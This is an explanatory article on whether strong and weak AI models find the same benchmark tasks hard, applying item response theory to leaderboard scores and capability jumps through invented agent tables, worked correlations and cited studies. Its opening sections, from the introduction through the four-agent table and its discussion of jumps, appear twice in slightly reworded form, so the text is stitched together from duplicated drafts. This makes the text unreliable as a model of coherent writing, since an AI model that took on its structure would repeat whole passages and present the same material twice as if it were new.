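# Do weak and strong AI models find the same tasks hard? Difficulty rankings and the measurement of capability jumps

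## The question, the score table and the terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model solves, and developers use it to compare different models or successive versions of one model. The comparison is simplest if all models find the same tasks hard. A stronger model then solves every task a weaker one solves, plus some harder ones, and progress can be measured on a single scale. If models differ in what they find hard, two of them can get the same score by solving different tasks, and a reader cannot tell from the score which tasks either model can solve.

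In human testing, psychologists call this property invariant item ordering. *Do items order?* (2020), a paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, defines it to mean that if one of two test items is harder for one person, it is harder for everyone. The paper treats this as an empirical claim about people that could be false, and notes that item response models, the standard statistical models of test answers, build in an assumption about whether it holds before they are fitted to any data. Whether the property holds for AI models is also an empirical question.

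The question comes up in practice when a new model scores much higher than its predecessors, because it may be better at everything or may have gained something they lacked. The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. But it scored 164 on the version for software engineering, one of the most common uses of these models, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

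The standings have since changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 stood at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models tasks from the organisation's own work, and neither met its standard for an employee.

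### Four agents and six tasks

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers run four agents ten times on each of six tasks, three in programming and three in mathematics. An agent here is a model together with the software and settings under which it works. The definition includes the software because changing it can change the result. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes every result of its benchmark as a property of the model and one fixed scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that succeed.

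| Agent | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Each cell is a *per-task success rate*, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. Sorting a row from highest rate to lowest gives that agent's *difficulty ranking*, from easiest task to hardest. Agent B succeeds twice as often as agent A on average, but both have the same ranking: Code 1, Maths 1, Code 2, Maths 2, Code 3, Maths 3. A difficulty ranking is *invariant* if it is the same for agents of every strength, as it is for A and B.

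Agent C has the same average as B but different scores on individual tasks. It succeeds in 80% of its runs on Code 3, compared with 20% for B, and is well behind B on the first two mathematics tasks. This is *specialisation*, meaning that agents differ in which tasks they do well, beyond any difference in their overall strength. Agent D's success rates put the first five tasks in the same order as A's and B's, but D succeeds in 90% of its runs on Maths 3, which none of the other agents ever solved.

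Suppose A is last year's agent and B, C and D are three possible successors. Each successor doubles the average score from 30 to 60, so a leaderboard would show three identical jumps. B gains 30 points in programming and 30 in mathematics. This is a *uniform jump*, a large gain of similar size on all kinds of task. C gains 53 points in programming and 7 in mathematics, which is close to a pure *category jump*, a large gain confined to one kind of task. D gains 13 points in programming and 47 in mathematics, which also resembles a category jump, but Maths 3 alone accounts for half of D's total gain. On the other five tasks, D raises the average from 36 to 54. Category averages can therefore mislead too, because only the individual cells show that most of D's gain in mathematics comes from one task.

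Real leaderboards contain rows like those of B and C. The benchmark by Turkel and her colleagues consists of 84 core tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for building games. Each of 13 models attempted every task 16 times.

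## The question, the score table and the terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI models. The result is usually a single score, the share of tasks a model solves, which developers use to compare different models or successive versions of one model. The comparison is simplest if the same tasks are hard for all models. A stronger model then solves everything a weaker one solves plus some harder tasks, and progress is movement along one scale. If different tasks are hard for different models, two models can reach the same score by solving different tasks, and a reader cannot infer from the score what either model can do.

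In human testing, psychologists call this property invariant item ordering. *Do items order?* (2020), a paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, defines it to mean that if one test item is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. This is a factual claim that can turn out false, but researchers who use item response models, the standard statistical models of test answers, usually take a position on it before they look at any data.

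In practice the question comes up when a new model scores much higher than its predecessors. It may be better at everything, or it may have gained an ability they lacked. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top place with 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

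The standings have since changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 stood at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. The next leaders were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models tasks from the organisation's own work, and neither met its standard for an employee.

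### Four agents and six tasks

Suppose that researchers run each of four agents ten times on each of six tasks, three in programming and three in mathematics. An agent is a model together with the software and settings it runs with. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes every result on its benchmark to the model and one fixed scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. The table below gives the percentage of runs that succeed, using invented figures.

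| Agent | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Each cell is a *per-task success rate*, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. Sorting a row from the highest rate to the lowest gives that agent's *difficulty ranking*, from the easiest task to the hardest. Agent B succeeds twice as often as agent A on average, yet both have the same ranking: Code 1, Maths 1, Code 2, Maths 2, Code 3, Maths 3. A difficulty ranking is *invariant* if it is the same for agents of every strength.

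Agent C has the same average as B, but it succeeds in 80% of its runs on Code 3, where B succeeds in 20%, and does much worse than B on the first two mathematics tasks. This is *specialisation*, a difference in which tasks agents do well that their overall strength doesn't explain. The first five tasks have the same order of difficulty for Agent D as for A and B, but D succeeds in 90% of its runs on Maths 3, which the other agents never solved.

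Let A be last year's agent and B, C and D be three possible successors. Each doubles the average from 30 to 60, so a leaderboard would show three identical jumps. B gains 30 points in both programming and mathematics. This is a *uniform jump*, a large gain of similar size on all kinds of task. C gains 53 points in programming and 7 in mathematics, which is close to a pure *category jump*, a large gain confined to one kind of task. D gains 13 points in programming and 47 in mathematics, which also resembles a category jump, but half of D's total gain comes from Maths 3 alone. On the other five tasks, D's average rises only from 36 to 54.

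Real leaderboards contain rows like those of B and C. The benchmark of Turkel and colleagues has 84 core tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for building games, and each of 13 models attempted every task 16 times. The five best models finished within 1.1 percentage points of one another, at about 51%. A task counts as solved here if a model passed most of its attempts. Each of the five solved between 41 and 44 tasks, but only 27 tasks were solved by all five, and 58 were solved by at least one. Some of that gap is luck, since a model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt may or may not pass most of them. To measure this, the researchers simulated five identical models with the same pooled success rates. Typically, 37 tasks were solved by all five simulated models and 47 by at least one, a much smaller gap than the one between the real models.

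The models' rankings depend on the kind of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of the 13 on tasks that require writing scripts and eighth on tasks that require changing the game scene directly. Claude Opus 4.8 came fifth on the scripting tasks and first on the scene tasks. The Claude, GPT and GLM families each gained about six points from an older model to a newer one, but these jumps came on different kinds of work.

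### Comparing rows and comparing columns

Researchers can use a table like this to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. Comparing rows shows whether two agents find the same tasks hard, and so whether the difficulty ranking is invariant. Comparing columns shows whether the agents rank in the same order on two tasks, or on two whole benchmarks.

Two rows of the table can put the tasks in the same order of difficulty even when the columns put the agents in different orders. For both agent B and agent C, the order from easiest to hardest is Code 1, Code 2, Maths 2, Maths 3. But C scores higher on Code 2, by 90 to 80, and B scores higher on Maths 2, by 70 to 30, so which agent is better depends on the task.

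The reverse happens with agents A and C. C does at least as well as A on all six tasks, so their order never reverses from one task to another. But their difficulty rankings differ, since Code 3 is harder than Maths 1 for A (10 against 50) and easier for C (80 against 60).

The two comparisons can give different answers because each ignores some of the information in the table. Adding the same amount to every cell in a row makes an agent stronger without changing its difficulty ranking, and adding the same amount to every cell in a column makes a task easier without changing the order of the agents. The answers can differ only when scores can fall between 0 and 100. If every cell were 0 or 100, any two columns that put two agents in opposite orders would include one task that only the first agent solves and one that only the second solves, so the rows would conflict as well. This may be why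 people so readily confuse the two questions, since they look the same on a test where each agent gets one mark per task, right or wrong.

Two well-known correlations are both about 0.73 by coincidence, but they measure different things. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran each agent about eight times on each task and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents. This compares rows of the score table, and it means that agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Epoch AI compared columns and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on another.

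Other findings about columns need the same care. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, shortened more than 100 benchmarks and kept the order of the models nearly unchanged, with an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between the short and full versions. A shortened benchmark could put agents in the right order even if their difficulty rankings were quite different. On *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, the order of the models changes between categories. Sonnet 4.6 leads four of the eight, while other models lead on work, travel and software development. But every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, so the columns for those tasks contain only zeros and cannot be used to rank the agents.

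Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, use the columns of the score table to argue against any single scale of ability. Using data on 112 models and ten benchmarks, they compared pairs of models and measured what share of the weaker model's correct answers the stronger one got wrong. A strict order of models would make that share zero, but for many pairs it was well above zero. The data hold only one right-or-wrong mark for each model and question, so some reversals would occur by luck even between models that share both orders. The result rules out a strict order in the marks but leaves open whether the underlying success rates share a difficulty ranking.

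### Measuring agreement

Three correlation coefficients are common, and all range from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the numbers. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of items in the same order in both lists, minus the share in opposite orders.

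For agents B and C the Spearman correlation works out as follows, with rank 1 for the easiest task.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Maths 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rank for C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. When there are no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks. With six tasks, this is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. The Kendall correlation for the same two rows is 0.60, because 12 of the 15 pairs of tasks are in the same order in both rows and 3 are in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is also 0.60. The two agents' scores on Code 3 are 60 points apart, even though 0.71 sounds like close agreement.

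The tasks rank in the same order for agents A and B, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.94 because B's gains over A are uneven. Such unevenness is expected when scores flatten out near the top of a benchmark, and Epoch AI cites it as the reason for using rank correlations. In a short list, though, a single task can change a rank correlation greatly. Agents B and D have a Spearman correlation of 0.14, which rises to 1 when Maths 3 is dropped.

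### Three candidate answers

The simplest possibility is that all agents share one difficulty ranking. They differ only in how far down the list of tasks they get, as A and B do, and any two rows show the same order of difficulty except where random variation or scores of 0% or 100% obscure it. A jump is then a large increase on a single scale, and one score describes it adequately.

Some evidence supports this picture less strongly than it appears to. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the tasks newer models were the first to unlock tend to be harder. It counts a task as unlocked when a model solves it in at least two independent runs, and defines difficulty by the median success rate across the same models. A task that only the latest model solves has a low median by construction,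 so the finding would look much the same if the newest models had their own difficulty ranking.

A second possibility is that agents share most of one difficulty ranking, but particular agents or families of agents depart from it in places, as agent C does. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, report something close to this for the columns of the table, the models. Across their 820 reasoning problems, the overall order of the models holds in most categories, with a few exceptions where one model is unusually strong, such as GPT 5.4 Pro on puzzles and Claude 4.6 Opus on reasoning about time. They attribute this stability to the problems, most of which draw on several kinds of reasoning at once. Turkel and colleagues' tasks divide more cleanly by kind of work, which may be why the order of the models changes more there. If this second possibility is right, an overall score is a fair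 summary of strength, but a jump needs checking category by category.

The remaining possibility is that difficulty rankings change with strength. Strong agents, whoever built them, would regularly find some of the tasks that are hardest for weak agents easy, or struggle with tasks that weak agents handle well. Agents of similar strength would have similar rankings, and agreement would fall as the gap in strength grew. *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can tell if a string of symbols obeys a given grammar, shows roughly this pattern. Most models agree on which examples are hard, but two small ones, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini, agree less with the rest than the rest do among themselves, and correlate positively with each other. This is probably because these two tend to call any string grammatical. A ranking can therefore change because of a bias in how models answer, rather than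 a new ability.

The table cannot establish that difficulty rankings change with strength, even though agent D solves Maths 3 and no other agent does. B and C are as strong as D on average and fail Maths 3 every time, so D may be specialised in something narrow. Deciding between these explanations would require testing agents stronger than D, preferably from several developers. If nearly all of them solved Maths 3 easily, the ranking would have changed with strength, but if only agents related to D did, specialisation would be the better explanation.

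## Measurement models: when one difficulty ranking holds for every test-taker

Psychologists have the same problem with human test-takers and have built a series of statistical models to deal with it. In each model, the chance that a test-taker solves a task depends on the test-taker's ability and on properties of the task. All test-takers must share one difficulty ranking in the strictest model, but in some of the most widely used models the ranking can reverse between weak and strong test-takers, even though these models include only one ability.

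### Guttman's perfect scale

Louis Guttman's model, from the 1940s, involves no chance. A test-taker solves every task whose difficulty is at or below their ability and fails every task above it, so whoever solves a task also solves all the easier ones. Guttman presented the method as a way to rank people by their answers to questions, and the US Army's research branch used it to study soldiers' morale. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace the idea to work by Walker in 1931.

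Six tasks have 64 possible patterns of success and failure. A perfect Guttman scale allows only seven of them, one for each total from zero to six, so the total score identifies which tasks a test-taker solved. The score table's ranking of agents and its ranking of tasks then both hold.

We can apply this to the four invented agents by counting a task as solved if more than half of an agent's runs succeed. Agent A solves Code 1. Agent B solves Code 1, Maths 1, Code 2 and Maths 2, so A and B fit on one scale. Agent C also solves four tasks, but Code 3 instead of Maths 2, so no single order of tasks fits both B and C.

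Real answers almost never fit Guttman's model perfectly, partly because of luck. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one task and 60% on another, and attempts each once, it has a 6% chance of failing the easier task and solving the harder one. Guttman's model treats every such reversal as a violation. Later models give each task a probability of success instead of a certain pass or fail.

### The Rasch model

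The Danish statistician Georg Rasch kept the single ranking and added chance. His model gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability P of success depends only on the difference between them:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when P is 50% and rises with P. A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time.

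Suppose two tasks have difficulties 0 and 1. A test-taker with ability −2 succeeds 12% of the time on the easier task and 5% on the harder one. At ability 2, the figures are 88% and 73%. The gap in percentage points changes with ability, but the gap in log-odds is always 1 because ability cancels when we subtract one task's log-odds from the other's. The task with the lower difficulty is therefore easier for every test-taker.

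Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, treated this cancellation as the purpose of the model. He argued that a comparison of two people should not depend on which items they answered or who else took the test, and that a comparison of two items should not depend on which people answered them or which other items were in the test.

Because ability cancels out, researchers can also test whether the Rasch model holds. Among test-takers who solve exactly one of the two tasks above, the odds that they solved the easier one are e^(1 − 0), or about 2.7 to 1, whatever their ability. So about 73% of this group should have solved the easier task, among weak and strong test-takers alike. If the share were 73% among the weak test-takers but 40% among the strong ones, the order of difficulty would be reversed for the strong ones, and the Rasch model would not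 hold.

Rasch ran a check of this kind by counting the mistakes children made when they read several texts aloud. Under his model, a child who made twice as many mistakes in total as another should be expected to make twice as many on each text. He grouped the children by their totals and compared the groups' average number of mistakes on each text. Apart from random variation, the averages followed this pattern, whereas they would have departed from it if poor readers had found some texts disproportionately hard.

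Researchers in Rasch's tradition treat his model as a standard for tests to meet. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that when data and model disagree, these researchers look for a fault in the items, the raters or the concept instead of switching to a more flexible model. This suits someone who is building a test and can discard items that don't fit. It is less useful for finding out whether AI agents share a difficulty ranking, because removing every task with an unusual pattern will make it seem that they do. Fitting the model doesn't show that agents share a ranking either, since it produces a single ranking from any data. Evidence for a shared ranking comes from how well it predicts the results of weak and strong agents separately.

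### Curves that cross

The two-parameter model gives each task a second number, its discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

If discrimination, a, is the same for all tasks, as in the Rasch model, the tasks have the same difficulty order for every test-taker. If a varies, the order can differ between test-takers. For example, a task with discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0 is easier than one with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5 for test-takers with ability below about 0.67, but harder for those above it.

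| Ability of the agent | Success on the shallow task | Success on the steep task |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 2/3 | 58% | 58% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

Agents with more ability do better on both tasks, so the agents rank in the same order on each. But the curves cross at an ability of 2/3, so the steep task is harder for agents below that point and the shallow task is harder for agents above it. A common ranking of agents therefore does not imply a common ranking of tasks.

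Now suppose that last year's agent has ability −2 and its successor has ability 2. Last year's agent almost never solves the steep task and the successor almost always does, so it looks like a task that only strong models can solve. The shallow task is much easier than the steep one for last year's agent, but harder for the successor. The example contains only one ability, and both curves are smooth, so the successor has not acquired a special skill, even though its results might suggest one.

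The difficulty parameter does not show this reversal. It is the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time, so the steep task is rated harder (0.5 against 0), even though every agent with ability above 2/3 is more likely to succeed on it than on the other task. A list of tasks sorted by this parameter therefore need not match any given agent's difficulty ranking.

Any two tasks with different discriminations have curves that cross. Setting their log-odds equal gives the ability at which they cross, (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂). For tasks with discriminations of 1 and 1.1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, the curves cross at an ability of 22, where an agent would solve both tasks practically every time. The ranking of those two tasks is therefore fixed in practice. A reversal appears in results only if researchers test agents on both sides of the crossing, and far enough from it for the difference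 between the two tasks' success rates to exceed the noise.

Guessing can also reverse a ranking, even among tasks with equal discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the success rate of a test-taker with very little ability:

P = c + (1 − c) × (the two-parameter probability)

A benchmark that mixes multiple-choice and open-ended questions can have different difficulty rankings for weak and strong agents because of how the questions are scored. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options might have a floor of 25% and a difficulty of 2, while an open-ended question has no floor and a difficulty of 0. If both have a discrimination of 1, an agent with ability −2 succeeds 26% of the time on the multiple-choice question and 12% on the open-ended one. An agent with ability 2 succeeds 63% of the time on the multiple-choice question and 88% on the open-ended one.

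Ligtvoet (2010) points out in *Essays on Invariant Item Ordering* that neither the two-parameter nor the three-parameter model implies an invariant ordering, so a good fit to either is no evidence of one. Average scores are no evidence either, because one item can be harder than another on average but easier for some of the people tested. Ligtvoet complains that test users regularly overlook this. In many intelligence tests for children, older children skip the easiest items, and testing stops when a child fails, say, three items in a row. Both rules assume that the items have the same order of difficulty for every child, but the people who construct the tests usually do not check this.

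### Mokken's two models

Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, dropped the formulas and kept only assumptions about order. Mokken and Lewis describe the approach in *A nonparametric approach to the analysis of dichotomous item responses* (1982) as a generalisation of Guttman's scale. It has two versions, one with stronger assumptions than the other.

The weaker version, the monotone homogeneity model, assumes that all tasks measure one ability, that the chance of success on a task never falls as ability rises, and that tasks are locally independent. Local independence means that once a test-taker's ability is known, success on one task gives no further information about success on another. The curves can otherwise have any shape. The stronger version, the double monotonicity model, adds that no two curves cross. The shallow and steep tasks above satisfy the weaker model but not the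 stronger one.

Monotone homogeneity gives a common order of agents on every task, and double monotonicity adds a common order of tasks for every agent. Double monotonicity requires less than the Rasch model, because curves can differ in steepness as long as they don't cross within the range of abilities tested. For tasks scored right or wrong, only models whose curves do not cross imply an invariant ordering, a result Ligtvoet credits to Sijtsma and Junker's *A survey of theory and methods of invariant item ordering* (1996).

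Ligtvoet proposes a way to look for crossings without choosing a formula. For each pair of items, the researcher groups test-takers by their total score on all the other items and compares the pair's average scores within each group. If the item that is harder overall is significantly easier in any group, the pair has no invariant order. Groups with low totals would do better on the shallow task, and groups with high totals would do better on the steep one.

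The method can miss real crossings and report ones that don't exist. Ligtvoet simulated tests of ten items, each with five score levels, taken by 433 people. With weakly discriminating items, the method detected 92% of the tests whose curves crossed, but it also reported crossings in 35% of the tests that had none. With moderately discriminating items, it detected nearly all the crossings, and the false alarms fell to 10%. Larger samples reduced the false alarms further.

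A single measure of agreement, such as the coefficient H^T, does much worse. H^T compares each person's item scores with the totals of everyone else, which makes it similar to an average correlation between agents. Ligtvoet compared two three-item tests with the same difficulties and the same average discrimination. The item curves crossed in only one of the tests, but H^T was about 0.50 for both, because it mainly reflects how far apart the curves are. Similarly, a moderate correlation between AI agents could mean that their difficulty rankings differ, or that the tasks are too close in difficulty for any ranking to be stable.

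### More than one ability

Under all of these models, a stronger agent has at least as good a chance as a weaker one on every task, so comparing agents can help distinguish a steep curve from specialisation. Code 3 is harder than Maths 1 for agent A but easier for agent C. On its own, this reversal could come from a single ability if Code 3 were about nine times as discriminating as Maths 1. But agent B does better than C on Maths 1 and worse on Code 3, which two rising curves on one ability scale could produce only by chance.

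Multidimensional models allow for it by giving each test-taker several abilities. In the most common kind, the log-odds of success are a weighted sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here θ₁ might be ability in programming and θ₂ ability in mathematics. The weights set how much the task depends on each, and d sets its difficulty. Two agents with the same average ability can then do well on different tasks, and both orders in the table can fail to hold.

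In this model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Sijtsma and Junker contrast it with models that multiply the probabilities of success on each component, so that a task requires all of them. Suppose a task needs both programming and mathematics, and each component follows the Rasch model with difficulty 0. An agent with ability 4 in programming and −2 in mathematics succeeds on the programming component 98% of the time and on the mathematics component 12% of the time, so it completes the task about 12% of the time. If a new version raises only its mathematics ability to 2, the success rate rises to 86%. A gain in one ability can therefore look like a sudden gain on every task that requires it, including tasks that a benchmark classifies as programming.

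Adding abilities to a model always improves the fit, so researchers need a reason to stop. In principle, they stop when local independence holds, meaning that the abilities explain all the association between success on one task and success on another. Sijtsma and Junker warn that if analysts also relax the other assumptions, the model merely restates the data. A second ability is convincing if it predicts how agents do on tasks that weren't used to estimate it.

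*Differential item functioning* is a more local failure of the single scale, in which a task is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. Suppose agents from two developers all have ability 1, but a task has difficulty 0 for the first developer's agents and 2 for the second's. The first group succeeds 73% of the time and the second 27%. Because the agents have equal ability, this is a form of specialisation rather than a ranking that changes with strength.

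Detecting whether a task's difficulty differs between two groups of agents requires an assumption about the other tasks. If every task were harder by the same amount for one developer's agents, the results would look exactly as if those agents were weaker. Researchers therefore choose anchor tasks that they assume are equally hard for equally able agents in both groups, use them to put the groups on a common scale, and look for other tasks whose difficulty still differs between the groups.

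Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the difficulty rankings of 250 mathematics problems across 11 languages, using about 100 language models. The same models answered every version, so the groups compared were languages. The rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50, and was 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. The disagreement came from particular problems that moved across almost the whole list, while others kept nearly the same rank in every language. Anchors must be stable, so the researchers chose the quarter of problems with the most stable ranks, which probably sharpens the contrast between the anchors and the other problems somewhat.

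The latent space item response model takes another approach and needs no groups or named abilities. It places agents and tasks as points on a shared map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, who fitted it to 1,348 language models, write it as

log(P / (1 − P)) = θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖

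where θₘ is the overall performance of model m, βᵢ is the easiness of item i, and the last term is the distance between the model's position zₘ and the item's position wᵢ. If all distances are equal, what remains is the Rasch model. Suppose two language models both have θ = 1 and two items both have β = 1, and each model sits on top of one item and 3 units from the other. Each model succeeds 88% of the time on its near item and 27% on its far one, so they have opposite difficulty rankings and equal averages.

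In a multidimensional model, having more of an ability is always better, whereas a position on the map is neither good nor bad in itself. The distance term can therefore represent specialisation separately from strength. The drawback is that researchers have to work out what the distances mean by comparing neighbouring items and identifying what they share, which may be a skill or something as trivial as the same correct answer.

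### From human test-takers to AI agents

Psychologists developed these models for people, but the formulas do not depend on a theory of the human mind. Sijtsma and Junker say the underlying psychological model "was not deep", though it was adequate for many purposes of large-scale testing. Applying the formulas to AI does require their statistical assumptions to hold, and some of these are harder to defend for AI agents than for schoolchildren.

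The most doubtful assumption is that test-takers are independent. The usual way of estimating task parameters treats them as separate draws from a population. Sijtsma and Junker suggest that this may hold when test-takers share a relevant background, and so have no hidden groupings, and did not collaborate on their answers. AI agents have hidden groupings because developers often make many variants of one base model, and different developers train on much of the same text. For example, Luo and colleagues' data include two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals differ by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761.

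Testing related agents gives less information than testing the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose a study tests 100 agents, ten from each of ten families, and results on a task correlate at 0.5 within each family. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, so the study estimates the task's average success rate about as precisely as if it had tested 18 independent agents. Agreement within a family is also weaker evidence that one difficulty ranking holds for every agent, because related agents may fail the same tasks due to shared gaps that an agent from another family might not have.

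Rasch's method avoids part of this problem. Ability cancels out when he compares two items, so he doesn't need to assume anything about how abilities are distributed in a population, and a lopsided collection of agents is not a problem in itself. But he still assumed that one person's responses are unaffected by another's, which was meant to ensure statistical independence. Shared ancestry breaks that independence even if the agents never communicate.

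The small number of agents is a separate problem. A two-parameter fit to the Roblox benchmark of Turkel and colleagues would have to estimate 168 task parameters, two for each task, from the results of only 13 models. Sample size is a problem in human testing too, even though the samples are much larger. Ligtvoet calculated that, under ideal circumstances, a sample of realistic size can reliably establish a strict order for only about six items. Most of the test-takers would also have to come from the extremes of ability, where people are scarcest.

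Psychologists can rarely give someone the same item twenty times, because people learn from a test and remember it. An AI agent can attempt a task as often as the budget allows, provided its weights stay fixed and it keeps no record of earlier runs. Researchers can then estimate each agent's average score on each task directly and compare two agents' difficulty rankings without modeling a population. However, repeated runs of the same agents cannot show whether a ranking extends to untested agents.

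Some evidence suggests that task parameters are reproducible. Dhar and colleagues split their language models into two halves, fitted the two- and three-parameter models to each half separately, and found strong agreement within each language. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and had been tuned to follow instructions, so the two halves were alike in ways that a small model and a frontier model are not. Agreement across languages was weaker, especially for discrimination. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the two-parameter model's difficulty estimates for the mathematics problems scored 0.53 across languages, and its discrimination estimates scored 0.19. Since discriminations determine where curves cross, a reversal predicted from one version of a benchmark may not occur in another. Capability indices that use this family of models,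 treating each benchmark as a single task, depend on the same kind of estimate.

Even the assumption that success never falls as ability rises can fail. Sijtsma and Junker report that small dips are common in human data. They suggest that people of middling ability sometimes use a complicated strategy that produces more errors than a crude one would. The small models in *RELIC* that tended to call any string grammatical are a likely AI counterpart. A model that always does this gets every grammatical string right without checking the grammar, so a somewhat better model that has started to check may do worse on those strings.

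Sachdeva and Boudol compared human and AI scales directly, with both people and language models as raters. Nine language models answered ten survey questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, to measure how hateful the comments were. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to these answers and compared it with one fitted to the answers of 11,143 people. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, two of the ten questions changed rank, and the language models needed far more extreme comments than people did before they would agree that a text dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The comments correspond to test-takers here and the questions to tasks, so the order of test-takers nearly held while the order of tasks shifted. Difficulties calibrated on people therefore need checking against AI results before anyone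 uses them to rank tasks for AI agents.

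## What a rank correlation between two agents can and cannot show

Researchers usually compare two agents' difficulty rankings by computing a Pearson or Spearman correlation between their per-task success rates. Whether a value such as 0.7 is high or low depends on the number of runs, the mix of tasks and the gap in strength between the agents. This is easiest to see with invented agents, whose true success rates are known.

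### Noise from too few runs

Suppose two agents have the same true success rate p on each task, and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. The true correlation between the agents is 1. But a researcher who runs each agent k times per task observes only the share of runs that succeed, which differs from p by chance. The variance of this error is p(1 − p)/k, so it is largest on tasks that the agents solve about half the time.

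The two agents' errors are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between the lists, which stays at var(p), the variance of the true rates across tasks. They do add to the variance of each list. The expected Pearson correlation is therefore a ratio that psychologists call reliability:

reliability = var(p) / (var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)/k)

When the rates are evenly spread, var(p) is 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so the ratio simplifies to k/(k + 2). Two identical agents then have an expected correlation of 0.33 with one run per task, 0.71 with five and 0.91 with twenty. The Spearman correlation is the same in this example because every number of successes from 0 to k is equally likely, so the ranks are evenly spaced.

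Real success rates are usually less evenly spread, with more tasks near 0 and 1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a beta distribution describes them well if its two parameters are the model's average accuracy and one minus that accuracy. For a single run, the variance between tasks then equals the variance from chance within tasks, whatever the accuracy, so the reliability of an average over k runs is k/(k + 1).

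| Runs per task | Expected correlation, evenly spread rates | Expected correlation, Wang's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

These are the values for agents that agree perfectly. With about eight runs per task, Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of just over 0.7 between agents, which is closer to such a limit than to 1.

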